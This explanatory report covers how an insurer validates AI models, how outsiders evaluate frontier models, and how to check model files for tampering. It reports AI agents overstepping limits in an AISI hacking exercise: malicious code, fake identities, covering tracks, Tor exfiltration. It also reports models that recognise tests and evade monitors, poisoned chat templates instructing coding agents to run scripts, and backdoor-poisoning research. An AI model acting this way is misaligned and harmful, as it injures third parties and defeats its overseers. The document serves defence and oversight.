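Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their hospital, which it expected customers to do before using the model. But in 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Another Michigan team later found, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran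 and colleagues, 2024), that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis.

A supplier's figures, even if honest, may not measure what the buyer needs to know. The one hospital's figures show this, though they don't establish how the model performed elsewhere. If the insurer had bought its fraud model, the validator would need to ask the supplier how it defined fraud and which claims it used, and test the model on the insurer's own claims.

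In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve recommends much the same for bought models. It accepts that a supplier may refuse to hand over its code and data, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design and compare its outputs with real outcomes. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the bank should also document and justify any customisation.

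### Compare it with a simpler model

The validator should also check whether the insurer needs such a complicated model. A simple alternative might add up points for a few facts, such as how new the policy is and how many earlier claims the customer has made. Suppose the validator sets both models to a 5% false alarm rate, and on the same 200 frauds the simple one catches 160 and the complex one 170. The complex model catches 16 frauds that the simple one misses, and the simple one catches six that the complex one misses. The complex model's 5-point advantage then has a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 9.5 points. At £1,500 for each missed fraud, that advantage is worth £15,000 a month on average, but the true figure could be from about £1,000 to £29,000.

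If the complex model costs £10,000 a month more to run and explain, that evidence is too weak to justify the extra cost. A very large advantage is also suspect. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than an older statistical method. The advantage disappeared once they removed the leaks.

### Test subgroups and unusual inputs

A model's overall false alarm rate can hide a higher rate for one group of customers. Suppose the rate is 5% overall, but the model flags ten of the 100 honest motorcyclists in the test. The 95% confidence interval around that 10% runs from about 4% to 16%, so the difference could be chance. If the validator tests the model on 400 honest motorcyclists and the rate is still 10%, the interval narrows to about 7% to 13%, and the difference is almost certainly real.

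Checking many groups can also produce false leads. If a validator tests 20 non-overlapping groups that the model treats equally well, each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look different. The validator should list the groups in advance, including any that discrimination law protects, and check any suspicious result on new claims.

To test the model on unusual inputs, the validator needs invented claims as well as real ones. Some should contain errors, such as a loss dated next year, a missing amount, or an amount in pence instead of pounds. The model should reject these or send them to a person rather than return a confident score. Others should be legitimate but rare. For example, the validator could run the model on claims from a past hailstorm to see how many honest ones it flags. The validator could also change a claim by £1 to check that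 its score barely changes.

### Write down the limits and decide

The head of claims should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Suppose the whole 95% interval for the miss rate must lie below 20%. The model missed 30 of 200 frauds, and the simple formula puts the top of the interval at 19.95%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate, puts it at 20.6%. The insurer shouldn't approve a model just because somebody chose the more convenient formula. If the model also misses 15% of another 200 frauds, the top of the interval for all 400 falls to about 19%, and the model passes under either formula.

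The approval might then read:

- **Use:** home and motor claims, with a cut-off of 0.7. An investigator decides every flagged claim.
- **Limits:** no evidence for commercial vans, or for claims filed in the week after a major storm. A person handles both.
- **Conditions:** investigators open 300 random unflagged claims a month and report what they find to the validator.
- **Expiry:** approval ends if anyone retrains the model, moves the cut-off, changes an input or adds a product.

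The random files help the insurer notice drift, a change in the claims that makes the model less accurate after release. In urgent cases, the Federal Reserve allows a bank to use a model before full validation, provided the people affected know about the model's limitations and the bank adds controls, such as restricting its use. If the insurer can't wait, it could let the fraud model score claims for a month while investigators continue to choose files the old way. That would also give the validator a month of claims that cannot have leaked.

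### Validating the language-model assistant

The assistant goes through the same steps, but it writes text, and its answers vary between runs. The validator tests the model together with its written instructions and settings, because changing any of them can change the answers. The validator should test it on letters from the insurer's own customers, since the assistant's maker may have trained it on published tests.

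Suppose the validator gives the assistant 400 letters, runs each five times, and finds that 90% of the 2,000 answers are correct. Treating the answers as independent gives a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. But answers to the same letter tend to be right or wrong together. If their correlation is 0.6, the 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 590 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.4 points. Running 2,000 different letters once each would have given a more precise estimate.

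NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the test represents. Running the model on the same 400 letters a thousand times would measure its accuracy on those letters almost exactly, but the insurer would be nearly as unsure as before about its accuracy on next month's letters.

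Repeated runs are still useful because they show what kind of error the assistant makes. One assistant might always fail on the same 10% of letters, perhaps the handwritten ones. Another might fail on one run in ten for every letter. Both are right 90% of the time. Taking the majority answer from three independent runs would cut the second assistant's error rate to 2.8% but would not help the first, which would need a person to read the handwritten letters.

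A program can check the date and the amount against the correct values. The cause of the loss is harder to check, since "burst pipe" and "water escaped from a split joint" may both be right. The validator writes a marking guide, and two people use it to mark the same sample separately. If they often disagree, the guide is too vague for a person or an AI to use.

An AI grader can then mark the rest, but the validator has to test the grader first. Its overall agreement with people says little, because a grader that passed everything would agree with them on 90% of these answers. The validator needs to know how often it passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. If those rates are a and b, then

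true share correct = (share the grader passed − b) / (a − b).

Suppose the grader passes 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it passes 90% of the assistant's answers. The assistant's true score is then (0.90 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30), or about 88%. If the 30% was measured on only 40 wrong answers, it is uncertain enough that the true score could be anywhere from about 85% to 90%. The validator should therefore collect plenty of wrong answers to test the grader, even though the assistant produces few of them.

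NIST also published a draft guide in January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers how to choose a test, run it, and analyse and report the results. The draft would suit a validator who needs a checklist, though an automated test cannot show whether claims handlers will notice the assistant's mistakes.

### Proportionate relief or a weaker check

Bankers generally welcomed SR 26-2. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) quotes Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, who argued that the 2011 guidance predated generative AI and that the resulting uncertainty had held back innovation. There is a good case for relief at small banks. According to Orrick, regulators and the industry thought people were applying the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks.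 That guidance was aimed at banks with at least $1 billion in assets, while SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at those with more than $30 billion.

The new text also sets lower expectations for the largest banks. Orrick found that it drops detailed material on testing, including checks of a model's computer code, and places less emphasis on validators' independence. The 2011 text covered separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. The new one says that a validation's quality depends on its rigour, not on organisational structure. That is true of any single review, but separate reporting lines exist to keep reviews rigorous when a launch is late. A bank that removes them may not notice a loss of rigour until a model fails.

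Two opinion pieces in American Banker also disagree about regulators' decision to leave generative AI out of their model risk guidance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework did not fit language models but objects that regulators removed it without a replacement. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the exclusion, arguing that validating such tools before use is "nearly impossible" when their behaviour and uses keep changing.

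"Nearly impossible" is too strong for a tool like the claims assistant. The insurer downloaded the model, so nobody else can change it, and it has one narrow job that the validator can test. The argument is more convincing for a general assistant that a supplier updates every few weeks and staff use for whatever they like. Even then, a bank can ask for a fixed version, test its main uses and repeat the tests after each update.

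Politicians have pushed for tighter supervision. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the banking agencies. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks.

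The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that regulators planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", asking the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request was still only planned on July 9, when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it does not appear to have come out by early December. Such a request would not impose any rules. It helps agencies gather views before they decide whether to act, as The Daily Record (2026) explains.

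The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own. In November it published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order (OCC, 2026). The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much it can do by itself and how closely people oversee it. A simple agent that can make payments might therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

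The OCC's framework does not bind banks either. Its section on models, as described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), states that some existing principles may be useful, with the amount and independence of the work adapted to each use. A bank that wants to validate a language model properly now has official encouragement, but it must still choose its own sample sizes, pass marks and graders.

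## Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The insurer could validate its assistant because the assistant has one narrow job. The underlying model, like the models that run the insurer's coding agents, can also write software, explain chemistry and look for security flaws. The insurer can't test all of that, so it has to rely on other people's tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

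### Why it is hard for outsiders

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it has no obvious equivalent of the fraud model's miss rate. Evaluators mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a company's network, and dangerous tendencies, such as doing so when nobody asked. To measure an ability, they have to find the most the model can do, and what they find depends on how hard they try. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable AI agents appeared to be. An evaluator with limited computing power may therefore call a model harmless only because the test stopped too early.

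Few outsiders have that much computing power, or staff who can attack a network as skillfully as a professional hacker can. The developer also keeps its best models on its own servers and decides who may test them, for how long and with what information.

### What each kind of access shows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access: how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what the developer tells them, and how much time they get. Evaluators can draw quite different conclusions from each of the main kinds of access.

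| What the evaluator gets | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public version, after release | What ordinary users can make the model do | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| An unreleased version without safeguards | Roughly what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards | Abilities that the evaluator's questions don't bring out |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it could not do a task or chose not to | Anything the model does not write down |
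| The probability of each word, and permission to train the model further | How likely a rare answer is, and which abilities return after a little training | Behaviour that the extra training does not bring out |
| The weights and the activity inside the model | Some hidden abilities and behaviour that questioning misses | Activity that nobody yet knows how to interpret |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | Whether the developer's own tests were sound and its claims are true | Whatever the developer leaves out |

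Word probabilities help most with rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the 0.1% rate directly, at least for that exact answer.

The insurer downloaded the assistant's model, so it has the weights, which outside evaluators of the leading commercial models rarely get. But it has probably never seen the full training data or the developer's internal test results.

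Developers worry that deeper access will help someone copy a model or learn how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators run approved operations on them, or by inviting evaluators to work on site.

Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week or less to test the models. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. But during a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators saw.

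### Who does the testing, and who pays

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 and funds it with taxpayers' money. It tests leading models before release and publishes some of its results, along with its testing software. Its closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In a joint test, the two found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, an AISI post from October 2026, lists a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its partners, which appears to be CAISI's new name.

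Government evaluators can draw on national security expertise that private firms lack. They also work together through a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, which finished its first guide to good practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

AISI can't force a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly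 (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The administration reversed its request after 17 days.

METR, the nonprofit behind the study of maintainers' decisions, also tests unreleased models. It relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Private firms such as Irregular, which runs hacking tests for OpenAI, are more likely to depend on money from the companies they test.

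Outsiders rarely see the terms of these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access to confidential material through private contracts, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. If no report is published, it could therefore mean that nobody tested the model, or that someone did and the developer disliked the result.

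### Grading the assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much an audit relies on the developer's word. At Level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor mainly examines particular systems and takes much of the developer's information on trust. At Level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, checks more claims directly and examines the whole company, including its security and how it uses models internally. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

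They recommend Level 1 for all developers near the frontier and Level 2 soon for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out Levels 3 and 4. At every level, they want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, much as the insurer's approval of the fraud model expires if anyone retrains it. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, and create a body to audit the auditors.

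Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that sell or perform such assessments, so they would benefit from more of them. The levels are still useful to a buyer. A supplier that advertises an "independent audit" should be able to say which claims the auditor checked and which it accepted without checking.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the strongest provisions for outside evaluation. It asks companies that sign it to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. Evaluators must get "appropriate" access, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The code does not define "appropriate", which is why Charnock and colleagues wrote their scheme. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code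 to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine companies that provide general-purpose models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on developers' disclosures.

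A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use new models, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The administration was still refusing to release details of the framework in early November, according to The Information. Without those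 details, outsiders cannot judge how good the government's tests are.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test gives too favourable a result.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate is

2% × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4%,

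a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.4% more precisely. The evaluator can't simply multiply by five either, because nobody knows how many tests the model recognised without mentioning it.

OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its predecessor. But the model's system card, the safety report released with it, also listed more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These results alone don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a real workplace.

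Test environments often contain clues that they are tests. In April, AISI described an agent confined to an isolated computer with countermeasures in place. The agent still worked out AISI's name, identified one of its staff, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also try to suppress the activity associated with the idea of being tested and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

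Awareness can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that nothing in the test is real.

### The AI Security Institute incident

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking safeguards and left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, in ten runs, that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

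In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the runs within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring caught it, because nobody had set up monitoring for the exercise itself.

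Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure is a poor guide to how often it would overstep elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though other agents overstepped with correct instructions.

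Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, according to AISI (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated is still dangerous.

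Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays but more often mentioned that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models attacked less because of better training or because they recognized that they were being tested.

### A safer set-up

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October 1, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring, changed how it designs tests and resumed most of its work. Its experience and a similar case at Irregular suggest the following steps:

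1. Block the internet unless someone justifies the need for it. Put any tools the agent needs on an internal server, then try to reach an outside website from inside the test.
2. Give invented targets addresses that nobody can register, such as those ending in ".test".
3. Write down what the agent may attack, how it may use any outside connection, and that it must not contact people.
4. Solve the task in the intended way before giving it to an agent.
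5. Watch each run as it happens, with a program that can stop it.
6. Delete accounts, files and messages between runs.
7. Decide in advance who can halt the test and who will warn anyone affected.

Irregular's case shows why the first two steps matter. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The name of an invented target happened to match that of a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site.

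Written instructions help, but an agent can still break them. AISI had listed which networks the agents could attack, and it now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. However, cutting off the internet can make a model look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands, and may make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested. An insurer testing its own coding agents needs less realism, so it should keep them away from real payments and customers.

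### Assurance or reputation

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to safety problems, cited by Brundage and colleagues, that AISI and CAISI found before release and developers then addressed. AISI also publishes results that developers would be unlikely to publicize themselves. In September, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

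Preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents that an earlier search did not find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. While gathering records for METR, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has eight weeks, wide access to transcripts, and interviews with employees who are allowed to share confidential information, which is far more than a typical evaluation before release provides.

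Sceptics can answer that the developer still decides whether outside evaluation happens. A company can offer a week of limited access, name the evaluator in its launch material and release the model whatever the result. The least careful companies don't have to take part, and careful ones bear costs that their competitors avoid. The September episode also showed that a government can interrupt the testing with a request.

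As with security tests of code, even a short evaluation can prove that a problem exists, but the value of a clean result depends on how likely the test is to miss a problem. Suppose one in five new models has some dangerous ability, and tests for it never raise false alarms. If a week of questioning misses the ability 60% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has it only from 20% to 13%. A longer test with deeper access that misses it 20% of the time would lower the chance to about 5%.

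When a supplier cites an outside evaluation, the insurer should ask which version the evaluator tested, for how long, with which safeguards on, and whether the supplier could have blocked the report. If the supplier won't answer, the insurer should give a clean result almost no weight.

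## Checking model files for tampering

Even a thorough outside evaluation covers only the copy that the evaluator tested. The insurer downloaded its copy of the assistant's model from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and somebody could have altered the files on the way. Somebody could also alter the fraud model as it moves from the team that trained it to a rented server.

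A delivered model carries three risks. Its files may run hostile code when someone opens them. The files may differ from those the maker released. The weights may also contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in a letter. Passing a check for one risk is no evidence that the model is free of the others.

| Check | Hostile code | Swapped or altered files | Backdoor in the weights |
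|---|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | Blocks the most common route | No help | No help |
| Malware scan | Catches many known methods | No help | No help |
| Hash or signature | No help if the maker's own files are hostile | Detects any change | No help if the maker signed a model that already had one |
| Backdoor scan | No help | No help | Catches some kinds |

### Use a format that holds only data

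Many models come as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. Opening the file therefore means running a program that a stranger may have written. The newer formats Safetensors and GGUF store the weights in a fixed layout without such instructions.

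Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories (the folders that hold each model) in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models have probably moved to safer formats, but the 9.3% figure leaves out the older models that people still download.

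If a model comes only as a pickle file, the insurer can open it with a restricted loader, which blocks any function not on an approved list. The standard restricted loader blocked at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues checked, and some software libraries turn it off so that their models will load. It is safer to convert the file to Safetensors on an isolated machine and delete the original.

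A safe format protects only the weights file, but the same folder usually also holds settings and sometimes Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that an AI agent published in November. The model's settings file directed the loading program to code that stole passwords and keys. This code ran if the user had turned on an option to trust code from the model's folder, so the insurer should leave that option off. The security firm JFrog uncovered the campaign after the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

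### Scan every file before loading it

A scanner examines a file without running its instructions. It has trouble telling malicious files from harmless ones because both use some of the same functions.

Qin and colleagues inspected 685 pickle files that had no result from Hugging Face's own scan and found nothing malicious in them. PickleScan, the tool Hugging Face uses, flagged 22.8% of the files it could read, and Fickling, another scanner, flagged 99.4%. ModelScan flagged none but could not read about 30% of the files. It also missed both examples of a new attack that the researchers had devised. None of the three tools could read seven malicious files that other researchers had packaged to evade scanners. The insurer should treat a file that a scanner cannot read as having failed the check.

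The researchers' scanner, DITTO, works out what each suspicious instruction would do, then has a language model judge whether that is a normal part of loading. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Zero misses in 92 files is consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 3%, by the formula the validator used for unflagged claims. The 92 files also included the new attack, which DITTO was built to catch.

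A pickle scanner would not have helped with the largest recent case. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site in November and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. All five were GGUF files. Two of them, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows program for taking over a computer stored after the weights, where loading programs never look. (Safetensors loaders reject a file with extra bytes like these.)

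To get users to start the hidden program, the attacker edited the chat template, a small script that arranges each conversation into the text a model reads. The new template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would start the program if a user copied and ran it. In the other three models, the template contained an instruction for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Hugging Face has disabled all five models, but one copy was still available on another site, Ollama, when *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported the case.

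Chat templates also come with Safetensors models, usually as a separate file. The templates are short enough for a person to read, and the insurer should have someone do so.

### Compare hashes and verify signatures

A file may also not be what its name suggests. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports on fake copies of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency for an attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

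A hash is a checksum, like those on the insurer's list of approved packages. Changing one letter of a file gives a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is meant to be practically impossible. If the hash of the insurer's copy matches the one the maker published, the insurer has the maker's file.

The published hash should come from a source other than the download page, because an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. Attackers do target download sites. For example, Hugging Face confirmed in July that it had suffered a cyberattack powered by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*).

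A signature also identifies who vouched for the files. The maker signs the files' hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software that does this for models of any format or size. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the project, has since turned the software's signature format into a standard. When the insurer verifies a model with this software, it enters the signer's expected identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. A valid signature from anyone else then fails the check. NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting the standard, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project.

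A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the files since someone with the maker's key signed them, but not that the maker is honest, that the training data was clean or that the files are safe to open. Mir2k could have signed both of its models. A thief with the maker's key could sign anything, and an intruder in the maker's training system could get a tampered model signed without touching the key. Google (2025) acknowledges that signing protects users only if the training infrastructure was not compromised.

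An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the insurer should also check the version. Signing schemes may also need replacing. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name any algorithms.

### Record what was approved and check it at every load

The insurer then needs an inventory of each model it has approved. For each one, the inventory should list:

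- the source, the exact version and the hash of every file, including the settings and the chat template
- who signed the files, and when the insurer verified the signature
- the model it was built from, and any training since
- each set of training data, with its hash and the people who could change it
- the software that loads the model
- the scans it passed, with the version of each scanner

The inventory needs protection too. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), aims to make such records tamper-proof.

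The inventory's entry on training data will be mostly blank for the assistant, because the insurer has never seen that data, but it can be complete for the fraud model. If the insurer later learns that a corrupt investigator cleared false claims, it can use the inventory to find which versions of the fraud model were trained on those claims.

Approval covers only the files as they were on the day of the check. Mir2k uploaded its models on November 22 and 24, then changed the templates on November 26. According to ThreatRoundup, copies downloaded before that change contain the hidden program but not the instruction that leads users to start it. If someone had approved a model on November 24, a server that automatically fetched the latest version would have received that instruction two days later.

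The insurer should therefore use a fixed version of the model and have the loading program recalculate every hash each time it starts. If any hash differs from the inventory, the model should not load. At a gigabyte a second, checking a 16-gigabyte model takes 16 seconds. The insurer should keep the inventory on a separate system, since an intruder on the model's server could otherwise change both the file and the inventory. A mismatch can result from an attack or from a failing disk that corrupted the file.

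A file that was already malicious when the insurer approved it will always match its approved hash, so the insurer should rescan the files it already has when better scanners appear.

### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights until it predicts its training text well. Suppose a few hundred training documents contain an odd phrase that is always followed by the same unusual text. The model learns to produce that text after the phrase, and because the phrase appears nowhere else, the rest of the data doesn't correct this. Without the phrase, the model behaves normally. Security researchers call planting such documents data poisoning. Anyone can attempt it by publishing web pages that a model's maker might collect.

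The fraud model could get a backdoor in a similar way. A fraud ring might file small, honest claims for two years, all with receipts from the same obscure repair shop. Investigators would clear them, and the model might learn to treat the shop's name as a sign of an honest claim. The ring could then submit a false claim with a receipt from that shop.

An attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models respond to a trigger with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained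 on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Before this study, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

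However, gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless effect, and the study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor can survive them. They poisoned 0.1% of the text in the first stage, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The trigger was a kind of folder name that could turn up in ordinary work. With this trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests. The smallest, with 600 million, did so on 13.1%. With an artificial trigger that the attacker has to plant, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

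The 0.1% comes to about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At Hu and colleagues' lowest rate, which comes to about 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. So a few hundred documents may be enough to plant a backdoor that is dangerous but unreliable.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability and almost never ran the command without the trigger. The validator's 400 letters would probably not reveal a backdoor in the assistant either, no matter how many times the validator ran them, because the letters are unlikely to contain the trigger.

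### What backdoor scanners can find

A backdoor scanner has to find a trigger that nobody has described. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built one at Microsoft that relies on models memorising some of their training text, and poisoned examples especially well. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Some of the output will be memorised training text.
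2. Collect the strings that recur in that output.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary questions. A trigger tends to make the model's answers more predictable and unlike its usual ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
4. Take the ten most suspicious strings and check whether any of them really changes what the model does.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Two earlier scanners detected fewer backdoors in these models than the researchers had expected from those scanners' papers.

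The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also reports the suspected trigger, so the validator can check an alarm by typing the trigger in and seeing how the model responds.

Another approach is to look for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that one such test, as first published, flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained in smaller steps than the models used to set its threshold. A correction removed both false alarms without causing the test to miss any backdoored models. An insurer that buys a scanner should therefore try it on clean models from several makers before trusting the advertised false-alarm rate.

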